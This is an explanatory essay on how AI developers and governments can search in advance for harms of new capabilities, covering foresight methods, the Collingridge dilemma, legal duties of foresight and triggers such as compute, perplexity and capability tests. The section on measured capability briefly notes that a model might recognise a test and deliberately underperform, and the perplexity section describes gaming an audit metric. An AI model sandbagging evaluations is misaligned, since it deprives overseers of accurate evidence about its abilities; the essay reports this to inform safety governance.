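# Searching in advance for the harms of new AI capabilities: methods, duties and limits

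## The basic ideas: harm, foresight and the problem of timing

A structured search for harms is a procedure for finding out how a new ability of an AI system could hurt people before it does. Unlike informal worry, it uses participants and methods chosen beforehand and leaves a record that others can check. Harm here includes injury, financial loss and less tangible damage, such as the disappearance of a service that people relied on. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) points out that regulations, company rules and academic conferences now require AI developers to do some form of this looking ahead. Governments have tried it on new technologies since the early 1970s, and that experience produced the best-known objection to the practice and much of its vocabulary.

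### Capability, product and use

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone intended it or uses it yet. Examples include writing working computer code and keeping up a sympathetic conversation for an hour. A product is what a company builds around one or more capabilities and offers with an interface, a price and terms of service. A use is what a particular person or organisation does with the product in a particular setting. The same capability can be part of hundreds of products, and people use products in ways their makers never planned.

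Most harms of an AI capability depend on how people use it. Katzman and colleagues work through an imagined case in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs gives veterans a chatbot app for mental health support while they wait for a delayed appointment with a counsellor. Veterans might come to depend on the app and drop out of human counselling. The app might serve transgender veterans badly. The department might cite heavy use of the app as a reason to cut in-person services, which would be a harm even if the software had no faults. A fraudster who courts lonely people online could use the same capacity for sympathetic conversation to steal their savings. At a shop's help desk, the likeliest harm is that a customer gets wrong information about a refund. An engineer who tested only the underlying model could see much the same behaviour in all these settings.

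### Foresight, forecasting and risk assessment

People often use these words interchangeably, but the activities start from different material and end in different results.

| | Takes in | Produces | For the veterans' chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Early signs of change, trends, the views of experts and of people affected | Several plausible futures, with no claim about which will come | Accounts of veterans' counselling in five years' time if the app succeeds, if it fails, or if budgets shrink |
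| Forecasting | A defined event, a date and the evidence that bears on them | A probability, which anyone can score once the date has passed | The chance that the department cuts counselling hours by the end of next year |
| Risk assessment | A specific hazard and the steps that lead from it to harm | An estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be | How often the app would mishandle a message from a suicidal user, and how many injuries would follow |

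Official guides distinguish most firmly between the first two. According to the OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), forecasting tries to predict a single correct version of the future, while foresight works with several versions, chosen for their usefulness in making policy. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.) This is a little unfair to forecasters, since someone who gives an event a 20% chance also gives an 80% chance that it won't happen. The British government's *Futures Toolkit* objects more narrowly that traditional forecasting relies on past trends and so assumes the world will stay broadly the same. This is a good objection to extrapolating from old data, but it applies less to a forecaster who weighs whatever evidence there is.

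The main limit of forecasting is that nobody can put a probability on an event that nobody has thought to describe. Foresight supplies these descriptions. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (Government Office for Science, 2025) includes horizon scanning and scenarios among its methods. Horizon scanning is a systematic search of many sources for early signs of developments that may matter later, and scenarios describe what the future might be like. Risk assessment requires more information at the start than forecasting or foresight. The assessor must already have identified a hazard and have some idea of how it does damage, and often builds the final estimate from forecasts for each step leading to that damage.

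### The Collingridge dilemma

All this work gets easier with more information, but most information about a technology comes after people have started to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

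The effects of a new technology are hard to know at the start because a laboratory method does little to society until companies turn it into products, sell them widely and customers change their habits around them. Changing the technology later is difficult because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, firms and workers acquire a stake in it, and anyone who wants a change must overcome their resistance as well as pay for the change. For example, industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale, in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered in the 1970s that these chemicals deplete the ozone layer.

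Experience does not bear out the dilemma in its literal form, which would make control hopeless at every moment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know what exhaust gases do. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers understood less about how a disaster might unfold, but the danger was confined to a limited number of places run by competent operators, and the engineers could build in several layers of protection. Biologists who began to splice genes in the early 1970s knew even less about what could go wrong. They paused, assessed the risks and resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. The article acknowledges that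 it is hard to say whether this was good management or luck.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question three of the dilemma's assumptions: that a technology passes through an early stage and then a late one, that the knowledge worth having is knowledge of consequences, and that control comes from outside, chiefly from politicians. They argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so an assessor can question that purpose before there are any consequences to study, and the researchers can change course themselves. This seems about half right for AI. Developers often set out to produce a particular capability, but other capabilities emerge unplanned, and the dilemma still applies to those.

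To deal with the timing problem, Collingridge advised decision makers to prefer choices they could reverse cheaply rather than rely on better prediction. His measure was control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Where nobody could know that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since a failure then wastes less money. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He was also wary of the forecasts planners use to justify big commitments. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners assume generous growth in demand and build supply to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true because people acted on it.

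Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say over it, but never explained how to identify them in advance. Anyone who searches for harms faces the same problem early on.

### From technology assessment to anticipatory governance

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely consequences to inform the people who must make policy about it. In the United States it grew out of complaints by members of Congress in the 1960s that they had to judge large technical programmes on the testimony of the agencies and scientists who had proposed them. In 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to supply "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) recounts this history in detail.

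A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. The office could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board, so it never had a duty to examine every new technology. Its staff relied heavily on outside contractors and gave legislators information without recommending specific policies. Over more than two decades it produced about 750 documents, from full assessments to workshop proceedings. Its annual budget peaked at $21.3 million.

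The office closed on September 29, 1995, according to its commemorative collection, *The OTA Legacy*. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that Republican leaders had announced they would abolish it as part of the aims of their Contract With America, a programme for smaller government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the office's budget, argued that other agencies did the same work, though he granted that the office had done a good job. Some Republicans thought it biased, and its critical work on President Reagan's planned missile shield had angered several of them in the 1980s. Both supporters and opponents complained that it was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had made the relevant decision.

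This argument had little to do with how well the office had foreseen anything. Richard Sclove, in a later report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, did fault it for missing the social effects that can arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. But its closure is better evidence about timing and political trust than about whether foresight works. Congress never repealed the law that created it, and another congressional agency, the Government Accountability Office, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

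Advocates of anticipatory governance, which scholars were applying to nanotechnology by 2008, instead want institutions to be able to notice and respond to developments that nobody can predict in detail. The OECD defines it as building foresight into all of a government's work, from policy analysis to decisions, rather than leaving it to one expert office. Finland comes close to this. Its prime minister's office sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects at least once per term, and a standing Committee for the Future receives it. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) still includes technology assessment, alongside adaptive regulation, public engagement, international cooperation and attention to values throughout the innovation process.

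Katzman and colleagues turn the idea into a cycle of planning, foresight, action and evaluation for AI developers. They would judge the cycle by how people searched and what they did about their findings, not by whether their predictions came true. This is sound, because a team that foresees a harm and prevents it has done its job even though the predicted harm never happens. But it also removes the simplest check on whether the foresight was any good, since a team can follow every step carefully and still miss a harm that later occurs.

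### Why general-purpose AI is a harder case

Unlike a power station or an airliner, a general-purpose AI model has no single recognisable purpose. It can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and write software, and its developer cannot list in advance what people will ask of it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies this openness as a main source of difficulty, because the risks of a general capability depend on how people react to it, and those reactions come late. The article also places AI among the fields that include such varied activities under one name that a rule for the whole field may cover too much or too little. It predates current chatbots, which fit that description better than the AI of its time did. Knowledge of familiar routes to harm still helps, however. Fraud investigators, for example, can say a good deal about what cheaper and more fluent fraud would do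 without understanding how the model works.

Fast distribution also makes timing harder. Car regulators had time to catch up because the number of cars on the road grew over decades. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for all its users within hours, so a new capability or fault may reach millions of people before the first complaints come in. The company can reduce this risk by releasing the update to a small group first. It can also withdraw a bad update within hours, which keeps what Collingridge called the control cost low. That advantage shrinks as other businesses build on the new version, and it disappears if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have kept a copy.

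Another problem is how quickly AI systems change between reviews. Leading AI companies release new models several times a year. An assessment on the old OTA timetable would describe a system that its developer had replaced more than once before the report came out. Users also extend models by connecting them to other software or training them further on their own data, so a review can go out of date even without a new release.

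### The steps of a search

Searchers often go back a step when something new turns up, and many stop short of the end. A complete search runs in this order:

1. Trigger: an event or measurement sets off the search, such as a test result, a planned release or a training run above a certain size.
2. Gathering: the searchers collect early signs of what the capability could do and ask experts and affected people what they expect.
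3. Listing: they work from the capability to a list of who could suffer harm, and how.
4. Scenarios: they turn some of the listed harms into concrete accounts of how events might unfold, each step causing the next.
5. Estimation: they estimate how likely each harm is and how large the loss would be.
6. Decision: someone with the authority to do so releases, changes, delays or abandons the system, and records the reasons.

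## Is there a duty to look? The arguments for and against

When an AI system hurts someone in a way its makers never considered, they may reply that they had no idea it could. That is a good excuse only if they had no obligation to find out. The usual argument that they did have one runs as follows:

1. Anyone whose activity puts other people at risk must take reasonable care not to harm them.
2. Reasonable care includes a reasonable effort to find out what the risks are.
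3. Giving an AI system a new capability can put other people at risk.
4. So anyone who does this must make a reasonable effort to find out how it could cause harm, and ignorance that such an effort would have cured is no excuse.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, and the third is true of at least some capabilities. Most of the dispute is over the second, especially how much effort is reasonable when a harm is remote, has never happened before or depends on what strangers do.

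### Negligence, recklessness and distant effects

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, defends the second premise for researchers. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, she says that a reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but is at fault for not knowing. Suppose a landowner sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads to the neighbours. He was reckless if he knew it might spread and negligent if he never thought about how to control it, but he is to blame either way. Feinberg's list of ways to be negligent includes hasty scrutiny, wilful blindness to the size of a risk, and sincere but bad judgement, so even someone who looks for risks can be negligent.

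The usual legal test of how much foresight to expect from someone is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to ordinary citizens, because scientists work in close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. An investigator can check what a researcher's colleagues were worried about at the time. This is harder in AI, where companies do much of the leading work in private.

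Some scientists, including the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1947, have argued that the search for knowledge is so valuable that society should exempt them from responsibility for its social effects. Douglas replies that nobody ranks knowledge that high, since parents would not hand over their children for chemical testing however much scientists might learn. She also doubts that outsiders could take over the job of looking for harms. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, people on the project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. The project physicist Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found that this was impossible. Only people immersed in the work could have raised that worry and settled it. To do the same, overseers would need a say in every technical decision, and scientists would lose the independence that the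 exemption is supposed to protect.

Douglas's argument works best for harms that a well-informed colleague might spot. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas asks for more in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He observed that older ethics dealt with people who shared a time and place, and that nobody blamed a careful, well-meaning person for the remote effects of an act. He thought modern technology had made this inadequate, because its effects spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone. Ignorance is therefore no longer an excuse, and knowledge becomes "a prime duty". Jonas also saw that people will always know more about how to make things than about what those things will do. He concluded that they must admit this gap, and that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

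This last step is much more demanding than the rest. A landowner who can't tell whether his fire will spread can wait for rain, but with a general-purpose technology the uncertainty never ends, so a rule of restraint under ignorance provides no way to tell when it is acceptable to go ahead.

The same difficulty affects Jonas's best-known rule, from his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. According to Philopedia's online encyclopedia entry on the book, he held that where a technology might bring catastrophe, people should give worst cases more weight than hoped-for benefits. He called this the heuristics of fear. The idea, as Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains it in *Heurystyka strachu*, is that people recognise what matters to them when they see it at stake. The rule is hard to follow when making decisions, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any course of action,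 including doing nothing. It makes more sense as a rule about where to look first, since a team with limited time has good reason to search hardest for irreparable harms.

### Reasonable foreseeability in law

Courts face a version of the same problem whenever an injured person sues for negligence. A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, describes three points at which American courts apply this idea:

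- **Duty.** A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person any care at all. Most states consider foreseeability here, though Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped it at this stage.
- **Breach.** A jury decides whether the defendant was careful enough, given how likely and how severe an injury was and what precautions were available.
- **Proximate cause.** The jury decides whether the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness for the defendant to pay.

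The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because the guard could not have foreseen harm to someone standing where she was.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. In one of Abungu's imagined cases, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The family will say that anyone could foresee a death from a scheduling error, while the developer will say that nobody could have foreseen this chain of events inside the software. When juries consider breach, most state courts do not require that the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu wants judges to take a similar approach to duty, and to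 accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Abungu's main reason is that developers cause much of the unpredictability themselves, by choosing designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret. This is persuasive where a more predictable design would have worked. Where no such design existed, the developer could only choose whether to release the system, and the argument has to rest on that choice.

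This part of the law applies well to a duty to search. A developer could reasonably be expected to include "patient dies because of a scheduling error" in a list of possible harms, though it would be absurd to demand that they predict the exact malfunction.

Other parts of negligence law are a poor fit for a duty to look. The law imposes liability only after an injury, so a developer who never looks for harms owes nothing if none occur. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, points out that the general duty of care mainly covers harm to people's bodies and property, with more limited duties for other injuries. It would not cover most of the harm to veterans who lose human counselling because an app is popular.

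In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their systems. Any industry has this problem, but it is worse in AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies that build the most advanced models, and everyone else relies on them to understand the dangers. Liability also does little to prevent a harm so large that paying for it would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan still favours negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over AI, but concludes that governments also need to set rules in advance, with officials or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate properly. This is probably the best legal argument for a duty to search before anyone is hurt.

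### Lazar's defence of anticipation

Someone who accepts all this may still doubt that anybody can look ahead usefully. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grants that people predict complex social change badly. He defends anticipation anyway, especially in fields that meet four conditions:

1. Technical progress is rapid.
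2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be small.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing those outcomes in advance.

Lazar thinks AI clearly meets the first and third conditions, and treats the second as the contentious one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technologies often take a long time to become working products, which would leave more time to wait and see. Lazar answers that frontier AI companies already own or supply much of the software society depends on, and can deliver a new model as an update. Google's original method for ranking web pages took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, an advance in predicting which advertisements people would click could go from a conference to Facebook's 700 million users within months.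 These examples involve companies changing their own products, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a hospital would reorganise itself around AI. Lazar accepts that some sectors will be slow, but a late search does the most damage in the fast ones.

Lazar thinks AI is unusually promising on the fourth condition. Ethicists can advise on whether scientists should clone a human being, but they can't adjust the cloning process to suit human values. The designers of an AI agent can build in safeguards, choosing them according to what they expect to go wrong. Lazar also wants ethicists to look for good uses that nobody has thought to build, work that academics tend to neglect because reviewers are more comfortable with criticism.

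To keep speculation under control, he limits it to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and about existing social, political and economic structures. Both limits are necessary. If the analyst imagines a purely hypothetical machine, almost anything could follow and nobody can influence it. If the analyst also lets society change freely, the uncertainty grows further.

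Within the horizon, Lazar asks which features of a plausible system would make particular harms or benefits more likely if people used it in today's institutions. He does not try to predict how things will turn out overall. His main example is the language model agent, which carries out complex tasks without direct supervision. Such agents might stall because they are too unreliable, come to use a computer about as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. An analyst can study each case without deciding which will happen. For example, if capable agents arrive in an economy dominated by a few large platforms, one hazard is that they will concentrate power further, though regulators or designers could counteract this tendency.

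Transformative AI is the hard case. Lazar uses the term for systems that rapidly change almost every part of society and whose abilities are difficult to anticipate in detail. He suspects that it is still inside the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a broadly similar world. He acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree, and that looking beyond the horizon is usually a bad strategy. For these systems, he suggests starting with the developers' stated aims. Whether or not its plan succeeds, it is fair to ask a company that plans to build superintelligence how citizens would keep democratic control over it.

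### Objections and replies

The best-known attack on this kind of work came from a debate about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, complained that ethicists would begin with a bare possibility and end with a consequence that demanded attention at once. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann contrasted this reasoning with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it. He advised ethicists to examine the assumptions behind research already under way.

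Lazar's method answers much of this objection, since it continues to treat the "if" as hypothetical and requires a plausible route from existing systems. The objection applies even less to a search that starts from a test result, because the capability already exists and the uncertainty is about what people will do with it. Nordmann's caution also had a drawback. One of his examples of an "if" turned into a "then" was the idea that increasingly independent machines would require changes to the criminal law. Holding machines themselves responsible still looks like an odd remedy, but machines have become independent enough that Abungu is asking how courts should handle injuries by autonomous agents, and Ramakrishnan reports that American courts have begun to hear the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose models.

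One objection is that searching for future harms feeds hype. Nordmann argued that even people who condemn a promised future make it more believable by debating it as though it were on its way. Lazar replies that a conditional claim cannot plausibly add to hype, and that calling something "hype" does not refute progress that has already happened. The second point is right, but conditional claims can add to hype because journalists, investors and worried readers often drop the conditions, as happened in Nordmann's examples. Searchers can reduce this problem by recording, next to each hazard, what evidence would show that its condition has been met.

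**It draws attention away from present harms.** Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource. In his view, excitement about thought-controlled machines had overshadowed deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' movements and moods. Two years later, *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) repeated the warning about speculative ethics. Lazar argues that attention is not a fixed quantity, that whether one cause takes it from another is an empirical question, and that future harms may turn out to be more serious. This is a reasonable answer about public debate, but it doesn't help a six-person safety team with a release date, which does have to choose. The team's choice should depend on how severe and how preventable each harm is, and a harm that has already begun has the advantage of being measurable.

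**It assumes that technology determines outcomes.** Lazar largely accepts this objection to earlier writers, some of whom predicted that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in bubbles of agreement, or that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. He avoids the mistake by describing features that make an outcome more or less likely in a given setting. But such claims are hard to prove wrong. If agents turn out not to concentrate power, the analyst can say that other forces intervened, which leaves it unclear whether the analysis was sound.

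A related difficulty is that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Lazar thinks discrimination by machine-learning systems has done less damage than the research might have led people to fear, because researchers exposed the problem early and proposed remedies. Jonas made the point more generally in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books. He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it is therefore unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. Lazar's explanation may well be right, but he offers no measurement that would distinguish an averted harm from a false alarm.

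### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts on a suspected danger before the evidence is strong may impose expensive rules that prove unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, calls this the evidence dilemma. It resembles Collingridge's dilemma but emphasizes that decision makers must choose how much proof to demand while the technology keeps changing.

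Searching for a harm usually costs far less than a ban or a redesign, and people can agree to search while they still disagree about whether the danger is real. A search may also produce evidence sooner than waiting would. A duty to search is therefore easier to justify than a duty to act on every fear, but even a cheap search is worth doing only if its result could change someone's decision.

The dilemma remains, however. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, places forecasting the effects of AI on society among the most central goals of risk assessment, but also calls it very challenging. For example, no laboratory test will show whether veterans abandon human counselling over three years.

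A promise of further study can also become an excuse for putting off any decision. Whoever orders a search therefore needs to set a deadline and say what will happen in the meantime. Delaying a release that the company can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, should require less evidence than delaying one it can.

### Who owes the duty

Many people contribute to an AI system, and each of them can see and change different things.

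| | Well placed to see | Able to change | Why they can't carry the duty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Choices and possible errors deep inside the work | Their own methods, and what they raise with colleagues | They rarely control the product, and an employer can overrule them |
| Developers | What the model can do, often before anyone else | Design, safeguards, timing and terms of release | They profit from release and may fear what a search would find |
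| Deployers | The setting and the people affected | Whether and how to use the system there | They often can't examine the underlying model |
| Funders | Plans, before the work begins | Which projects get money, and on what conditions | They see little of the later uses |
| States | Effects that add up across many companies | The rules for everyone | They depend on developers for access and expertise |

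Douglas's argument begins with the individual scientist, but in a later talk, *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, she holds that the scientific community as a whole has more demanding obligations than any single scientist. This fits AI well. An engineer who improves a model's memory can't study every use of it, but can tell someone about a worrying test result. The employer then needs someone whose job is to follow it up.

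Jonas put the main burden on the state. His principle tells people to act so that genuine human life can continue, but he addressed it to public policy because he thought private conduct was too small in scale to matter. He also saw that governments would do the job badly, because they answer to present interests and "the unborn are powerless". His argument is strongest for harms that no single company causes, such as a gradual loss of skills across a profession. It is weaker for the dangers of one model, since officials would have to get most of their information from its developer.

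Lawyers have a similar problem when they assign blame after an accident. Fraser and Suzor (2025) note in *Locating fault for AI harms* that doctrines such as negligence may be hard to apply to complex chains of suppliers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, draws one possible boundary. It includes everyone, from designers to distributors and deployers, whose acts or omissions contributed to the harmful capability or the way the model was deployed. It excludes people whose contributions were "so temporally or functionally remote" that no reasonable court could treat them as a proximate cause. The boundary would normally include a company that retrained a model for a new purpose, but probably not an academic who published a general training method ten years earlier.

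The bill concerns who pays for damage, but who should search depends more on knowledge and power to act than on contribution to the harm. The developer should therefore examine what the model can do across many uses, because nobody else can do so before release. The deployer should examine the particular setting, and the developer should give it enough information to do that properly. Funders can ask for a plan at the start, when changes are easiest. The state should look for cumulative effects and check that the others have done their part. Without some such division, each party can easily leave a shared duty to the others.

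### Searching, stopping and publishing

Douglas separates the duty to search for harms from a duty to stop the research. People often resist the first because they suspect that it is really the second. She thinks most research should continue, sometimes with changes to how scientists carry it out, and that there is rarely a good case for forbidding a line of inquiry. Bethe's calculation, for example, was a search that allowed the work to go ahead. A decision to stop requires a further judgement that the likely harm outweighs the benefits and that no less drastic precaution would be enough. Jonas comes closer to joining the two duties, since he treats unresolved ignorance as grounds for restraint.

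Searching can expose a developer to greater blame, though. In Feinberg's terms, a developer who has never looked can at worst be negligent, while one who has found a serious danger and releases the system anyway, without good reason, is reckless. This gives companies a selfish motive to avoid finding out, which is why wilful blindness has to count as a fault. A developer who searches also takes on a duty to decide what to do about the findings and to be able to defend that decision.

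Whether to publish the findings is a separate question. Publishing lets outsiders check the work and helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but a detailed account of how to misuse a system may help people who want to misuse it. A developer can meet its duty to search without publishing every detail. It has much less excuse for withholding details from people who need them to prevent the harm, such as a hospital about to install the system or a regulator with the power to intervene.

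## Which advances should set off a search

Researchers post thousands of AI papers every month, and companies update their models continually. Nobody could investigate every advance in full, and a slightly faster way to train a translation system wouldn't warrant it. But a rule to search "when it seems important" leaves the decision to whoever would have to pay for the search. A standing obligation, which applies to every case of a defined kind, needs a trigger that people can check before they start searching.

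The main possible triggers for a search are the computing power used in training, the model's measured abilities, the time since the last search, a release or other expansion of access, and warning signs from outside the company.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers have to plan it before they start, so a safety team or regulator can know the figure before the new capability exists. A very large training run is also fairly hard to hide, because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

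The EU AI Act uses training compute as a trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Systemic risk here means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread harm at scale. The developer of such a model has extra duties, including assessing its risks before it goes on the market.

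More models cross a fixed compute threshold as developers gain more computing power. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that the threshold might soon fail to identify the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capability.

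A compute threshold can also miss powerful models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were writing rules that assumed progress came from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before answering a question. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same compute. A company can avoid the threshold by stopping a run just below it, or by spending its money on kinds of computation that the rule doesn't count. A very large run is still a good reason to look early, but a smaller run shouldn't be ignored just because it used less compute.

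### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring what all this computing power produces. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that AI companies should share figures on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The tester records the probability that the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word) and averages over a large sample:

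loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln P(correct token), and perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on this kind of prediction. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), he expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, which would make that level of loss a trigger for a search. He also proposes common limits on development, based on perplexity and other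 measurements, which companies would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own figures, but objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A Chinese technology column, 极客慢生活 (2026), reports the numbers behind the objection in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all had a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A trigger set at 0.88 would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable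 o3.

The gap lasted for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so perplexity would be a more useful alarm now than it was in 2024. Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods (summarised in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

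Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. OpenAI staff answered that this was easy to adjust for.

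Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a company that builds a very capable model which never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks incapable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, and Larsen and colleagues think the scheme would need either good faith or competent auditors. They still support it, though their other main concern is that companies under a cap would accumulate better algorithms without using them, then advance suddenly when the cap was lifted or broken.

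That concern applies when perplexity is used to limit development. If it only triggers a search for harms, development continues, so no unused progress builds up, and a false reading wastes some effort without halting a company's work. Perplexity therefore seems more useful for deciding when to search than for deciding when to stop development, as long as someone also tests the model after reinforcement learning.

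### Measured capability

Tests of the finished model measure its abilities regardless of which stage of training produced them. A company might, for example, begin a full search once a model can find and exploit a certain share of the security flaws in a test set. Such tests come closest to measuring what people worry about.

Capability triggers can fail because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A trigger set at 50% would not have set off a search after the first tests. A developer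 can therefore avoid a trigger by not trying very hard to bring out a model's abilities. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

Because a search takes time, safety plans often look for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that this works only if the dangerous ability depends on the precursor and the gap between them is long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. They grant that some sequences are predictable, since a model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But the same improvement may also produce both abilities at once, which leaves no warning period.

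### Elapsed time

Searching on fixed dates requires no measurement, and nobody can argue about whether a date has passed. It also catches harms that grow while the model stays the same, such as veterans gradually giving up human counselling for a chatbot.

Choosing the interval between reviews is difficult. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon: the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. By 2026 the horizon on METR's tasks was growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if an annual review examined a model capable of three-hour tasks, models would be able to do thirty-hour tasks by the next review.

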